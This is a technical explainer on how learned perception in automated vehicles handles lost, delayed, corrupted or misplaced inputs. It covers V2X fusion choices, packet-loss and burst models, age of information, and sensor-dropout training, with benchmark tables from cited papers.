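# Learned perception and control when inputs are lost, late or corrupted

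## How learned perception works and where its inputs come from

Learned perception uses trained neural networks to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Learned control uses such networks to choose actions, either from that description or directly from the sensor data. Automated road vehicles and many mobile robots rely on both. In a car, the perception network usually produces a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, and the rest of the driving software acts on that list. Engineers mostly train these networks on recordings in which every sensor worked and every measurement arrived on time, but on the road, sensors fail and radio links lose, delay or corrupt data.

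A car's own sensors can miss a hazard that a sensor elsewhere can detect. For example, when a car nears a junction, a van parked close to the corner may block all of the car's sensors from detecting a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. A sensor on a pole across the junction has a clear view of her, and if its observation reaches the car in time, the car can slow down early. The survey *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, describes a similar case, in which a parked food truck hides a running child and another vehicle reports him.

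The ego vehicle is the car whose perception and driving are being discussed. V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything", is wireless communication between the ego vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. Collaborative perception combines the ego vehicle's own sensor data with data from elsewhere.

### One frame, from sensor to brake

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a perception network whose steps are fairly typical. For each frame, the network takes in six camera images that together cover the full circle around the car, and one sweep from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points.

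The network first condenses each sensor's data into features, which are learned numbers with no hand-assigned meaning. An image of 256 by 704 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 88 cells, each with its own set of features. A second branch does the same for the LiDAR points.

The camera and LiDAR features do not line up, because an image cell corresponds to a direction and a LiDAR point to a location. A single image does not determine how far away anything is, so for every image cell the network estimates the probability of each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then spreads the cell's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. With six cameras, this gives about two million points. The network projects them onto a flat grid of the scene as seen from above, called the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, and combines the features that fall in the same square, which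 is about 0.4 metres wide. It places the LiDAR features on the same grid by discarding their height. Liu, Tang and colleagues save time by calculating in advance which image point belongs in which square, but this works only while each camera stays exactly where it was when calibrated.

To fuse the two grids, the network stacks them and runs them through further layers, which also even out small misalignments from wrong distance estimates. One detection "head" then marks the likely centres of objects in each class, while others estimate the objects' size, orientation and velocity. The whole computation takes about 119 milliseconds on the hardware used in the paper, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.7 metres.

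A planner takes the object list, usually together with a map, and picks a path for the next few seconds. A controller turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Commercial systems separate these stages somewhat less strictly. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), describes an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data and passes on learned features as well as objects. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company treats its detailed maps as one more input, and that a separate AI-based layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says it uses the extra layer because a single network from pixels to steering is hard to inspect.

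At the junction, the system can miss the pedestrian behind the van even when every part of it works correctly. The laser pulses stop at the van, so the grid squares behind it hold little or no data. The object list then contains the van but not the pedestrian, and the planner has no object to brake for.

### Three sources of input

The first source is the vehicle's own sensors. Liu, Tang and colleagues counted 29 cameras, 6 radars and 5 LiDARs on Waymo's cars. Waymo (2026) reports that the sixth generation of its system has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, each with higher resolution, plus microphones that pick up sirens. The sensor types overlap by design. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, LiDAR gives exact geometry, and radar measures speed and keeps working in rain and fog. A sensor can fail, as can its cable or the in-vehicle network that connects the car's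 computers, sensors and actuators. These links are short, and one manufacturer controls all of them.

The second source is observations from other vehicles and from roadside units, which reach the car through a much longer chain. Data about the pedestrian behind the van goes from the roadside sensor to a roadside computer, a transmitter, a radio in the car, and then over the in-vehicle network to the perception computer. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) describe the radio options in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*. Vehicles and roadside units can communicate directly, either over a relative of Wi-Fi called 802.11p or over the direct mode of the mobile-phone standards, which also works outside network coverage. They can also send data through the mobile network and its base stations, which adds more equipment that can break. The European standard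 for sharing detected objects sets the interval between messages at 100 milliseconds to one second. At the longest interval, the car's newest report of the pedestrian can be a second old even when everything is working.

The third source is remote services and people. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving*, describe a cloud platform that maintains maps, collects data from vehicles and roadside units, and lets trained operators drive a car from a distance, which is called remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant human only advises the automated system, which keeps control. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, with about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Even with a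 centre in the United States, a question and its answer therefore spend about 300 milliseconds in transit, on top of the time the person needs to think. This is quick enough for advice about a blocked road, but too slow for a pedestrian who steps out. Senator Markey's office, after an inquiry into seven operators in the United States, reported that the delay varied between companies and that each appeared to set its own limit.

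The links in this third case are the mobile network, the internet behind it, the data centre and the operator's workstation. A broken cable disables one car, but a failed data centre or mobile network simultaneously affects every car that depends on it.

### What one participant sends another

Shared observations can leave the sender at different stages of the pipeline, and the stage determines the size of the message. In early fusion, the sender transmits raw sensor data. In intermediate fusion it transmits features, usually on a BEV grid, and in late fusion only its finished object list. Huang and colleagues put this in formulas. Let X₁ be the ego vehicle's raw data and X₂ the sender's, let E be the encoder that extracts features and D the decoder that turns features into objects. Then the ego vehicle obtains its result as follows:

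- Early: D(E(fuse(X₁, X₂)))
- Intermediate: D(fuse(E(X₁), E(X₂)))
- Late: fuse(D(E(X₁)), D(E(X₂)))

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection* that a LiDAR scan of 100,000 points takes 1.6 million bytes, at 16 bytes per point for three coordinates and an intensity. They calculate that a detected object, described by eight numbers, takes 32 bytes.

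Before compression, the features in this network take up far more space than the raw scan. The full feature grid has 384 numbers for each of 288 by 288 squares, or about 127 million bytes at four bytes per number. A learned compressor shrinks it about a thousandfold, to some 120,000 bytes. Without the compressor, intermediate fusion would require sending more data than any other option.

At ten messages a second, the raw scans in Yu and colleagues' experiments need about 112 megabits per second, the compressed features about 10, and the object lists about 0.04. Todisco and colleagues report that 802.11p offers between 3 and 27 megabits per second, shared among all transmitters in range. Its successor peaks at 200 megabits per second on wider channels, and this capacity is also shared. *SimBEV2X* (2026), a dataset paper on collaborative perception, therefore considers early fusion, in which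 vehicles share raw sensor data, beyond current V2X systems.

Real object messages are larger than 32 bytes per object would suggest, because they also carry data that doesn't describe the objects. By Todisco and colleagues' figures, a message about the pedestrian alone would take roughly 150 bytes. Only 13 of those bytes describe her, and a security digest takes up more than half of the rest. *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (2026) assumes a 121-byte header and 52 bytes per object, which would make the same message 173 bytes, still tiny.

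Small messages can leave out information the car needs, though. If the roadside detector is unsure about the pedestrian and leaves her off its list, the car cannot recover that detection later, whereas raw data or features might have let it combine two weak signals into one detection. *SimBEV2X* points out that intermediate fusion assumes all participants use the same feature extractor, and that performance drops sharply when they do not. Cars from competing manufacturers are unlikely to use the same one. Late fusion works across makes, and Liu, Gao and colleagues call it the predominant solution in industry.

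### How researchers score detection

Comparing these options requires a measure of how good an object list is. The first part of this measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area (or volume) they cover together. If a car seen from above is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward, the overlap is 6 square metres and the total area is 10, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The same position error lowers the IoU more for smaller objects. For a pedestrian in a box of 60 by 60 centimetres, an error of 20 centimetres along one side brings the IoU down to 0.5.

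Average precision (AP) then measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false alarms. Suppose there are four real objects around the ego vehicle, one of them the hidden pedestrian. The detector returns four boxes, in order of falling confidence: right, right, wrong, right. At each point down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Yu and colleagues use eleven recall levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each level they take the best precision the detector achieves at that recall or higher, and AP is the average of these eleven values. Here precision is 1 for the six levels up to 0.5, 0.75 for the next two, and 0 for the last three, because the detector never finds the pedestrian. The average is 0.68, reported as an AP of 68. If a roadside message adds the pedestrian as a fifth box, AP rises to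 91. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes or, in some papers, over distance ranges.

AP gives every object of a class the same weight, so missing a pedestrian in the car's path lowers the score no more than missing one on a far pavement. Many published figures also leave out pedestrians. The figures below, from Yu and colleagues, cover only cars. They come from DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings from 28 intersections in which each vehicle is paired with one roadside unit. The roadside data in this test was 200 milliseconds old.

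| Fusion | Message content | Bytes per message | AP (from above, IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vehicle only) | – | 0 | 52.2 |
| Early | LiDAR points | 1,400,000 | 61.1 |
| Intermediate, three methods | Compressed features | 120,000 | 56.0, 58.2 and 63.2 |
| Late | Object boxes | 510 | 58.1 |

All of the shared variants outperform the vehicle on its own, but their ranking is less settled than the literature suggests. *SimBEV2X* ranks intermediate fusion first, while *SGCP* (2026), a paper on how vehicles should organise their sharing, ranks early fusion first. In the table, only one of the three intermediate methods beats early fusion, and it is the researchers' own design, built to compensate for delay. *DAIR-V2X* (2022) compared early and late fusion on synchronised data, using a stricter measure that includes height, and early fusion scored 50.0 against 41.9 for late fusion. Sharing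 half a kilobyte of boxes still achieves a good part of the gain, with less than a thousandth of the traffic.

### Why a missing input is a problem for a trained network

Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its average error over a set of examples is small. The examples represent a probability distribution of inputs, called the training distribution, and the low error describes only inputs drawn from it. Liu, Tang and colleagues trained and tested on nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which each of the 40,157 annotated samples contains six camera images and a LiDAR scan. Because no sample is missing a camera image, the training error does not depend on how the network responds when a camera is missing.

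A conventional program that needs six images and receives five will usually stop with an error or follow a branch that a programmer wrote for the case. A neural network has no such branch. Its input is an array of fixed size, so the surrounding software must fill the missing image's place, for example with zeros or the previous image. The network then computes an object list as usual, which may be nearly right or badly wrong. The behaviour is undefined in the sense that nobody specified the result and the training never shaped it, although the arithmetic is fully determined. Researchers call such a departure from the training distribution a distribution shift.

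Yu and colleagues measured the effect of late data rather than missing data. They trained a fusion network on roadside and vehicle data captured within 30 milliseconds of each other, then fed it older roadside data. AP fell from 63.5 to 57.9 at a delay of 200 milliseconds and to 54.2 at 500 milliseconds, not far above the vehicle-only detector's 52.2. Distribution shift explains only part of the drop, since old data also gives the wrong positions for moving cars, but the network had not been trained to discount old data.

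The same network fills grid squares with zeros wherever the roadside features do not reach, so its training data included zeros as a normal sign that a square lies outside the roadside sensor's coverage, but no grids that were zero everywhere because a message was lost. At the junction, a lost message would leave the squares behind the van blank. Unless the designers deliberately included such cases in the training data, it is a matter of chance whether the network's output then amounts to "nobody is there" or "nothing is known about this spot". An ordinary object list cannot express the difference anyway, because in both cases it contains one van and no pedestrian.

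## Lost, late, corrupted and misplaced: the ways an input can fail

A roadside sensor at a junction measures a pedestrian's position, and an approaching car needs that measurement within a fraction of a second. The measurement can be lost, arrive late, be corrupted or be assigned to the wrong location. Each fault needs a different response, so the car's software has to identify which one has occurred.

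Loss means some or all of the data never reaches the car. Networks split messages into packets, often of up to 1,500 bytes, and can drop some of a message's packets while delivering the rest. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) defines the packet delivery ratio as the number of packets a receiver gets divided by the number sent. The packet loss rate is one minus this ratio.

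Delayed data arrives intact but describes the scene as it was some time ago. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CICV5G*, recorded delays of up to 480 milliseconds between a car and a cloud server on a drive at 30 km/h. At that speed, the longest delay puts the server's record of the car's position 4 metres out. Jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next, can make messages arrive in clumps or in the wrong order. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, test fixed and irregular delays separately, keeping the average delay the same.

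Corruption means that the content itself is wrong, because of flipped bits on the radio link, for example, or dirt on the sensor.

Misplacement means the content is right but the car assigns it to the wrong position or moment. To use the roadside unit's report, the car has to convert it into its own coordinates, which requires the pose (position and heading) of both. A heading error of one degree shifts everything 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres. *SCORPION* (Zhu, Cho and colleagues) simulates position errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres in urban areas and 0.4 metres in rural ones. Clock errors also misplace moving objects. If two clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, a vehicle at 50 km/h appears 0.7 metres from its true position. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) notes that three earlier sets of real recordings, including DAIR-V2X, have clock errors of 30 to 50 milliseconds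 between participants. Scores on "synchronised" data from these sets therefore already include some misplacement.

A fault is announced if it leaves a sign that the receiver can check, such as an old timestamp. A silent fault leaves data that looks valid. Most faults can be either, depending on what the sender includes in the message and what the receiving software does with it.

| Fault | What can reveal it | When it stays silent |
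|---|---|---|
| Loss | A gap in the packets' sequence numbers | Software fills the gap with zeros or old data |
| Delay and jitter | Timestamps | The message has no timestamp, or the clocks disagree |
| Corruption on the link | A failed checksum | The damaged data happens to pass the check |
| Corruption at the sensor | A sensor's self-test, in some cases | The sensor returns plausible wrong values |
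| Pose or clock error | A mismatch with objects the car detects itself | The two fields of view do not overlap |

Even when messages are numbered, a receiver can't immediately tell that one has been lost. The European standard allows up to a second between object messages, so half a second without one can be normal. The receiver sees a gap in the numbering only when the next message arrives, and until then it can only use a time limit to judge whether a message was lost.

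### How bit errors become loss, and loss becomes delay

To catch bit errors, the sender computes a short number, called a checksum, from each packet's contents and appends it to the packet. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the packet if the results differ. With a 32-bit checksum, randomly scrambled data passes about once in 4.3 billion cases. Nearly all bit errors that the radio cannot repair therefore reach the perception software as missing packets rather than wrong values.

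Even a low bit error rate can cause noticeable loss. If each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a packet of 1,500 bytes (12,000 bits) contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.2%. *Effect of payload size on goodput when message segmentations occur* (2019) models bit errors on wireless links as arriving in bursts, so the same number of errors affects fewer packets.

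A checksum confirms only that the received data matches what the sender transmitted. If dirt on a roadside sensor hides a pedestrian, the sender computes a valid checksum for data that omits her.

A sender can also transmit missing packets again. In the simplest scheme, stop-and-wait, it sends one packet, waits for an acknowledgement, and repeats the packet if none comes. The data gets through eventually, but every failed attempt adds delay. TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, retransmits automatically and holds back later data until the missing packet arrives, so a single loss delays all the data behind it. Zhu and colleagues note that vehicle networks often use UDP, which does not retransmit. This is reasonable for the pedestrian's position, since a new measurement may be ready by the time a repeat of the old one arrives.

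The same bad link can thus appear as a loss rate in one study and as a delay in another. Zhang and colleagues sent their data over TCP and measured round-trip times, which averaged about 19 milliseconds at 10 to 33 messages a second but 28 milliseconds at 100 a second. They suspect queues or retransmissions caused the increase. When the connection broke altogether, they included the time to reconnect in the delay figure.

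Delay can also become loss at the receiver. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) counts a packet as lost if it arrives after its deadline.

### Why large messages rarely arrive whole

If a link loses each packet independently with probability L, a message of n packets arrives whole with probability (1 − L)ⁿ. *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compares compressed feature messages of 128 KB with uncompressed ones of 8 MB. Ignoring headers, the compressed message takes 88 packets of 1,500 bytes and the uncompressed one takes 5,593. At a loss rate of 1%, the compressed message arrives whole about 41% of the time (0.99⁸⁸), while the uncompressed one almost never does.

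Real losses cluster, for instance while a truck blocks the signal. The Gilbert-Elliott model describes this with a link that switches between a good and a bad state. In its simplest version, every packet arrives in the good state and none in the bad state. Between one packet and the next, a good link turns bad with probability p, and a bad link recovers with probability r. Over a long period the link must enter the bad state as often as it leaves it, so if L is the share of packets sent in the bad state, then (1 − L)p = Lr. This gives the loss rate and the average length B of a burst, in packets:

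L = p / (p + r), B = 1 / r

If p + r = 1, a packet is equally likely to be lost whether or not the previous one was, and the model reduces to independent loss. *The Burst Failure Influence on the H∞ Norm* (2018) points out that many combinations of p and r produce the same loss rate, so the loss rate alone does not describe a link.

*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), which presents a testbed for mobile-network standards, reports a mistake in emulating bursts of packet loss. For a device at the edge of a radio cell, its network emulator uses p = 1% and r = 35%, which gives a loss rate of 2.8% in bursts of 2.9 packets on average. Earlier versions passed only p to the emulator, so it produced independent losses, and one participant in the tests reported a loss rate of only 0.8% to 1.2%.

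At a loss rate of 1%, p must be 0.35% to give bursts of the same length. A message then arrives whole with probability (1 − L)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The table lists the results of both formulas for messages of different sizes, including the object list and raw LiDAR points from Yu and colleagues' comparison.

| Message | Packets | Arrives whole, independent loss of 1% | Arrives whole, 1% loss in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
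| Object list, 510 bytes | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| Compressed features, 128 KB | 88 | 41% | 73% |
| LiDAR points, 1.4 million bytes | 934 | 0.008% | 3.6% |
| Uncompressed features, 8 MB | 5,593 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Burst losses damage fewer of the 128 KB messages than independent losses do, but each damaged message loses more packets on average. Independent losses leave 59% of the messages incomplete, with an average of 1.5 packets missing from each incomplete message, while bursts leave 27% incomplete, with an average of 3.2 missing.

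How bursty a link's losses look also depends on the spacing between packets. According to *Exploiting the Path Propagation Time Differences in Multipath Transmission with FEC* (2009), losses on the same path are much burstier when packets are 5 milliseconds apart than when they are 100 milliseconds apart. Parameters fitted to ten short messages a second will therefore understate the bursts within one large message, whose packets are sent almost back to back.

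An incomplete message can still be useful if each packet can be interpreted on its own, as in the design by Zhu and colleagues. They give the usual capacity of a V2X packet as 50 to 300 bytes and use 280 in their example. Each grid square has 16 feature numbers and an index for its position in the grid, each taking 4 bytes, so four squares fit into a packet. If a packet is lost, the car loses four squares and can identify which ones. The drawback is that this design needs more packets. A square in Yang and colleagues' compressed grid takes 256 bytes, so only one would fit into each packet. The 128 KB message would need 512 packets, and at 1% loss all of them would arrive only 0.6% of the time.

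### What an empty square means

Researchers usually simulate loss on a feature grid with a reception mask M, which is 1 for every square that arrives and 0 for every square that does not. Yang and colleagues draw each value independently, with the same probability q of a 1 everywhere (a Bernoulli distribution). If S is the grid that the sender transmits, the car receives

S̃ = S ⊙ M

where ⊙ stands for multiplication square by square. Every lost square becomes zero. In this compressed grid a square corresponds to about 6.4 by 6.4 metres of road, so losing a single one can be enough to remove a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues also run a test with clustered losses, in which they delete blocks about 12.8 metres across.

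Suppose that on Monday nobody is standing behind the van at the junction. The roadside sensor has a clear view of the empty pavement, its encoder represents that square as zeros, and the message arrives whole. On Tuesday the pedestrian is there and her square contains large numbers, but the packet carrying them is lost. Monday's square is 0 × 1 = 0, and Tuesday's is some number times 0, which is also 0. If everything else is equal, the car has the same grid on both days, and its perception network will return the same object list. More training does not help, because a function cannot give two different outputs for the same input. Training can only shift the output towards whichever case was more common in the examples.

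The car's software could distinguish the two days because the packet indices identified the missing squares, but it lost that information when it filled the gaps with zeros. If it passes the mask to the network along with the features, Monday's square is the pair (0, 1) and Tuesday's is (0, 0). For Yang and colleagues' grid of 16 by 32 squares, the mask takes 64 bytes, and it uses no radio capacity because the car creates it when the packets arrive. Training must still include examples with missing squares, or the network won't learn to use the mask.

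A reception mask records only which squares arrived over the link. If a bus blocks the roadside sensor's view of the pavement, the square for that spot still arrives empty and gets a 1 in the mask, although no sensor has observed the spot. To distinguish unseen squares from empty ones, the sender would also have to transmit which squares it can see.

Published methods differ in whether and how they mark missing data. Zhu and colleagues mark the missing squares as masked and train a network to reconstruct them from the rest. Yazgan and colleagues attach a 0 or 1 to each earlier frame to record whether it is available, but the flag applies only to the whole frame. The reconstruction network in *LR-V2X* receives no mask, only the zero-filled features, the ego vehicle's features and the relative pose of the two participants. An encoder may seldom produce exact zeros for all 64 numbers in a square,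 so an all-zero square could in principle indicate missing data. But Yang and colleagues train the network only on complete messages, so it has no examples from which to learn this.

### Age of information

Average delay is a poor guide to how current the car's data is, because it covers only the messages that arrive. A link that delivers one message in three milliseconds and then nothing for ten seconds has an excellent average delay. Age of information avoids this problem. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as

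Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the current time and u(t) is the time at which the sender generated the newest data received so far.

Suppose the roadside unit measures the pedestrian's position every 100 milliseconds and each message takes 30 milliseconds to arrive. The age of the latest measurement received is 30 milliseconds when a message arrives and rises to 130 just before the next, for an average of 80. If one message is lost, the age reaches 230 milliseconds, and after three losses in a row it reaches 430. The age just before an update is called the peak age, and bursts of losses raise it most.

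The average age is the area under this sawtooth curve between two updates, divided by the time between them. For single-packet messages sent at intervals of T, with a fixed delay D and an independent probability q of arriving, it equals D + T(2 − q)/(2q). A loss rate of 10% raises the average in the example from 80 to 91 milliseconds, and 50% raises it to 180.

Yazgan and colleagues compute the age of each message by subtracting its capture time from the current time. This age is accurate only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If the sender's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead, the data will seem 50 milliseconds fresher than it is.

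### Measured loss and delay

Wu and colleagues measured a direct radio link between three cars and a roadside unit, using commercial equipment. In one test, the cars sent only LiDAR points from known objects and thinned them out enough to leave spare channel capacity. The link still lost 38% of packets, with a delay of about 31 milliseconds. The researchers attribute the losses to vehicle movement, interference and competition for the channel. If those losses were independent and the cars sent small messages ten times a second, the latest message received would be about 143 milliseconds old on average, compared with 81 without loss.

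The channel's limited capacity delayed larger messages. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the smallest feature messages, about 60 KB, took 298 milliseconds to transmit, and the largest from a single sender, 10 MB, took more than a minute.

Short messages can be much faster. *VALISENS* (2025) reports an average one-way delay of 3 milliseconds and a maximum of 5 at a test site in Dresden, where vehicles and roadside units exchanged standard status and object messages. Delay also depends on the equipment. *Light commodity devices for building vehicular ad hoc networks* (2025) compared consumer devices in two moving cars 25 metres apart and found average delays from about 10 milliseconds to more than 100 across device pairs.

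On mobile networks, rare long delays are a bigger concern than the average delay. Zhang and colleagues collected over 300,000 round-trip times on 5G networks at a test site at Tongji University. With good coverage, the averages were between 17 and 21 milliseconds, but between 0.1% and 1.3% of round trips took more than 100 milliseconds, and the longest took 694 milliseconds. At ten exchanges a second, a rate of 1.3% is about one such delay every eight seconds on average. In a rural zone where the site's private network had poor coverage, 22% of round trips took more than 100 milliseconds for a parked car and 61% for a car moving at 10 km/h. The moving car also lost its connection at times. On a public network in the same zone, the share was below 1%. Coverage made far more difference than speed, which had little effect up to 80 km/h.

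Perception researchers often test with heavier losses than these. Zhu and colleagues use rates from 12% in an open field to 32% on a rural road, based on 2010 measurements of an older radio technology, and then go up to 80%. Yang and colleagues' main test removes 90% of the squares. A steady 90% looks like a stress test rather than normal driving, given that Wu and colleagues measured 38%.

Congestion could still produce shortfalls of that size. At the rate Wu and colleagues measured for their smallest feature messages, the channel carries about 20,000 bytes in 100 milliseconds, less than a sixth of a 128 KB message. A sender transmitting ten such messages a second would fail to deliver most of each one in time. However, the missing part would probably be spread unevenly over the grid. Packets would wait in a queue until they were out of date, and a car passing behind a building might receive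 nothing for a second. Independent losses leave one square in ten intact, scattered across the scene, so a reconstruction network has some data nearby almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues leave congestion, delay, retransmission and bursts over time to future work.

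## Missing and corrupted sensors on the vehicle itself

A sensor on the car can stop sending data or start sending wrong data. Software can easily detect the missing data when a LiDAR cable breaks, but mud on a camera lens usually triggers no error.

Most researchers study both faults on nuScenes. They delete or damage one sensor's data in software and measure how far a detector's score falls. nuScenes does not use IoU to decide whether a detection counts. It checks whether the predicted centre lies within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of the true one, and mAP averages over these four limits and ten object classes. A second measure, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds:

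NDS = ½ · mAP + ½ · (1/5) · Σ (1 − min(1, eₖ))

The five errors e₁ to e₅ are the average errors in position (in metres), size, heading, velocity and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. They cover only objects the detector found, so NDS usually falls more slowly than mAP when a detector starts to miss objects. This makes mAP the more useful measure when the concern is missing a pedestrian in the road.

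### How fusion creates dependence on both sensors

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a parked van as a weighted average of a camera estimate, which is typically off by 2 metres, and a LiDAR estimate, which is typically off by 10 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the average is most accurate when each weight is proportional to one divided by the square of the typical error. The camera then gets 0.25% of the weight and the LiDAR 99.75%. Training on complete data pushes the weights towards these values.

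Suppose the van is 40 metres away when the LiDAR fails, and the software fills in a zero. The network estimates the distance as 0.0025 × 40 = 0.1 metres, although the camera's estimate is as accurate as before. If spray makes the LiDAR report 15 metres instead, the network estimates about 15.1 metres. A simple plausibility check would catch the first error but miss the second, because 15 metres is a normal distance for a van.

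Real fusion networks have millions of weights and no such simple formula, but they can depend on LiDAR just as heavily. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors under simulated failures, most of which came from nuScenes-R, a 2023 collection. The table gives some of the results in mAP. MoME is the paper's own detector.

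| Detector | All data | No LiDAR | No cameras | LiDAR covers only 120° | Mud on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 22.0 | 64.8 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 67.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without LiDAR, BEVFusion detects almost no objects, even though all six camera images are intact. Losing the cameras instead lowers BEVFusion's score by only about 10 points. DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scores 34.9 on the same dataset, so the images contain far more information than BEVFusion can extract from them without LiDAR.

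Some designs build in this imbalance. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, point out that detectors such as TransFusion use LiDAR to propose where objects might be and use images only as a supplement. Without LiDAR, TransFusion has no usable proposals and scores zero.

### Whether bad data is worse than none

Papers on robust fusion often argue that a corrupted sensor can do more harm than a missing one. In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan (2026) reports that fusing a corrupted sensor with a sound one can give worse panoptic segmentation than using the sound one alone. Panoptic segmentation assigns each LiDAR point to a class and, for countable things such as cars, to an individual object. Sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the panoptic quality of leading fusion methods by 5 to 16 points.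 This score combines how many segments the network finds with how well they overlap the true ones. Mohan, who is summarising his own research, gives no single-sensor score, so the range doesn't show how far the fusion methods fall below a single sensor.

For object detection, the table above shows the opposite. Park and colleagues report mAP scores for nine fusion detectors with muddy images and with no images, and all nine score higher with the muddy images. Mud hides only part of each image, though, and the rest remains useful. Even dark images help a little. On night recordings, TransFusion scores 39.8 with cameras and 37.5 in a LiDAR-only version.

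Noise across the whole image is a harder test. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) lists results on nuScenes-C, another collection of simulated corruptions from 2023. Random noise in the camera images lowers the fusion detector FUTR3D from 64.2 to 55.0 mAP. CenterPoint uses only LiDAR, so it keeps its clean score of 59.3, and FUTR3D goes from about 5 points ahead of it to about 4 points behind. BEVFusion falls only from 68.5 to 64.4 under the same noise, which is better than the 58.8 that Park and colleagues measured with blank images.

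Whether to ignore a damaged sensor depends mostly on how well the network works without it. A network that never trained without images can easily do better with a muddy image than with a blank one. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BEVFusion to work with cameras and LiDAR together or with either alone. It reaches an NDS of 69.7 with both and 69.6 with LiDAR alone, while mAP drops from 67.4 to 64.5. Judged by NDS, almost any damage to the images could make it better to ignore them.

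The tests by Essl and colleagues can't confirm this. Under the heaviest "camera fog", the network's NDS is 35.7, about half its LiDAR-only score, but they do not state whether the fog also affected the LiDAR data.

### Removing sensors during training

The most common remedy is modality dropout, which removes whole sensors at random during training. Let x_C and x_L be the camera and LiDAR data, y the true objects, f the network with weights θ, and ℓ the error of its output. Training then looks for the weights that minimise the average of

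ℓ( f_θ(m_C · x_C, m_L · x_L), y )

over all training examples and over random values of the switches m_C and m_L. In a common scheme, a third of the examples keep both sensors, a third lose the camera and a third lose the LiDAR. Weights that rely on LiDAR alone now produce a large error in a third of the examples, so training moves away from them.

In the van example, the network can learn to use the camera's value whenever the LiDAR's value is exactly zero. This rule does not help when the LiDAR reports 15 metres.

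Essl and colleagues include every training sample three times, once with both sensors, once with only LiDAR and once with only cameras. Their network averages the two BEV grids when both sensors are present and passes on the remaining grid unchanged when one is absent. The same layers then process the result. The network doesn't detect sensor failures, so a runtime monitor has to signal which sensor is absent.

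Compared with BEVFusion, this raises mAP from 56.4 to 64.5 with LiDAR alone and from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras alone. The camera result is still poor. UniBEV, a detector designed for missing sensors, reaches 35.0 with cameras alone, but only 64.2 when both sensors work. Essl and colleagues kept the layers that process each sensor's raw data fixed and trained only the later ones, which may have limited how well their network could learn to use images.

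Dropout prepares a network only for the sensor losses included in training. This probably explains why two papers report very different results for CMT without LiDAR: Park and colleagues measured 38.3 mAP, while Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, measured 0.26. Li and colleagues describe CMT's training as masking camera inputs at random, whereas Park and colleagues cite CMT for a scheme that removes either the camera or the LiDAR input. A gap this large would be unsurprising if the two groups tested versions trained differently, but neither paper explains it.

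Narayanan and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, use a dropout probability of 0.15 in their detector MambaFusion. They report how much of its score it retains after losing a sensor completely:

| Sensors lost | NDS retained | mAP retained | mAP, calculated from the clean score of 74.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 87.9% | 85.2% | 63.8 |
| LiDAR | 79.7% | 67.3% | 50.4 |

A score of 50.4 from cameras alone would be well above CMT's 38.3. However, the paper doesn't test any other detector under the same total losses, or MambaFusion without dropout, so how much dropout contributes is unknown. MambaFusion also combines eight successive frames, which helps a camera system judge distance.

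Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. On the nuScenes test set, the reported mAP and five error values give an NDS of about 76.2 by the formula above, but the paper reports 77.2. For the finished model on the validation set, one table gives an average position error of 0.618 metres and another gives 0.222. The retention figures are best treated as unconfirmed until someone repeats the tests.

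### A separate decoder for each sensor

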